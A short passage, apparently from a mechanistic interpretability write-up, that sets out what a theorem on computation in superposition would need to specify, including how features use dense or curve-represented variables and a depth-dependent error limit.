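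The theorem would also have to specify the computation, not just the number of variables. One group of neurons can combine a dense variable with every sparse feature in the same way, but if each feature uses the variable differently, superposition may offer no advantage in a single layer. The computation also matters for variables represented on a curve, such as a character count from 1 to 150. Each sparse feature needs a table with 150 entries if the output can be any yes-or-no function of the count, but only one angle if the output is a rotation of the curve.

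Finally, the theorem would need an error limit that depends on depth. A network can restore yes-or-no values after every layer, but it can restore a position only by rounding it to a limited set of points, which loses some precision.
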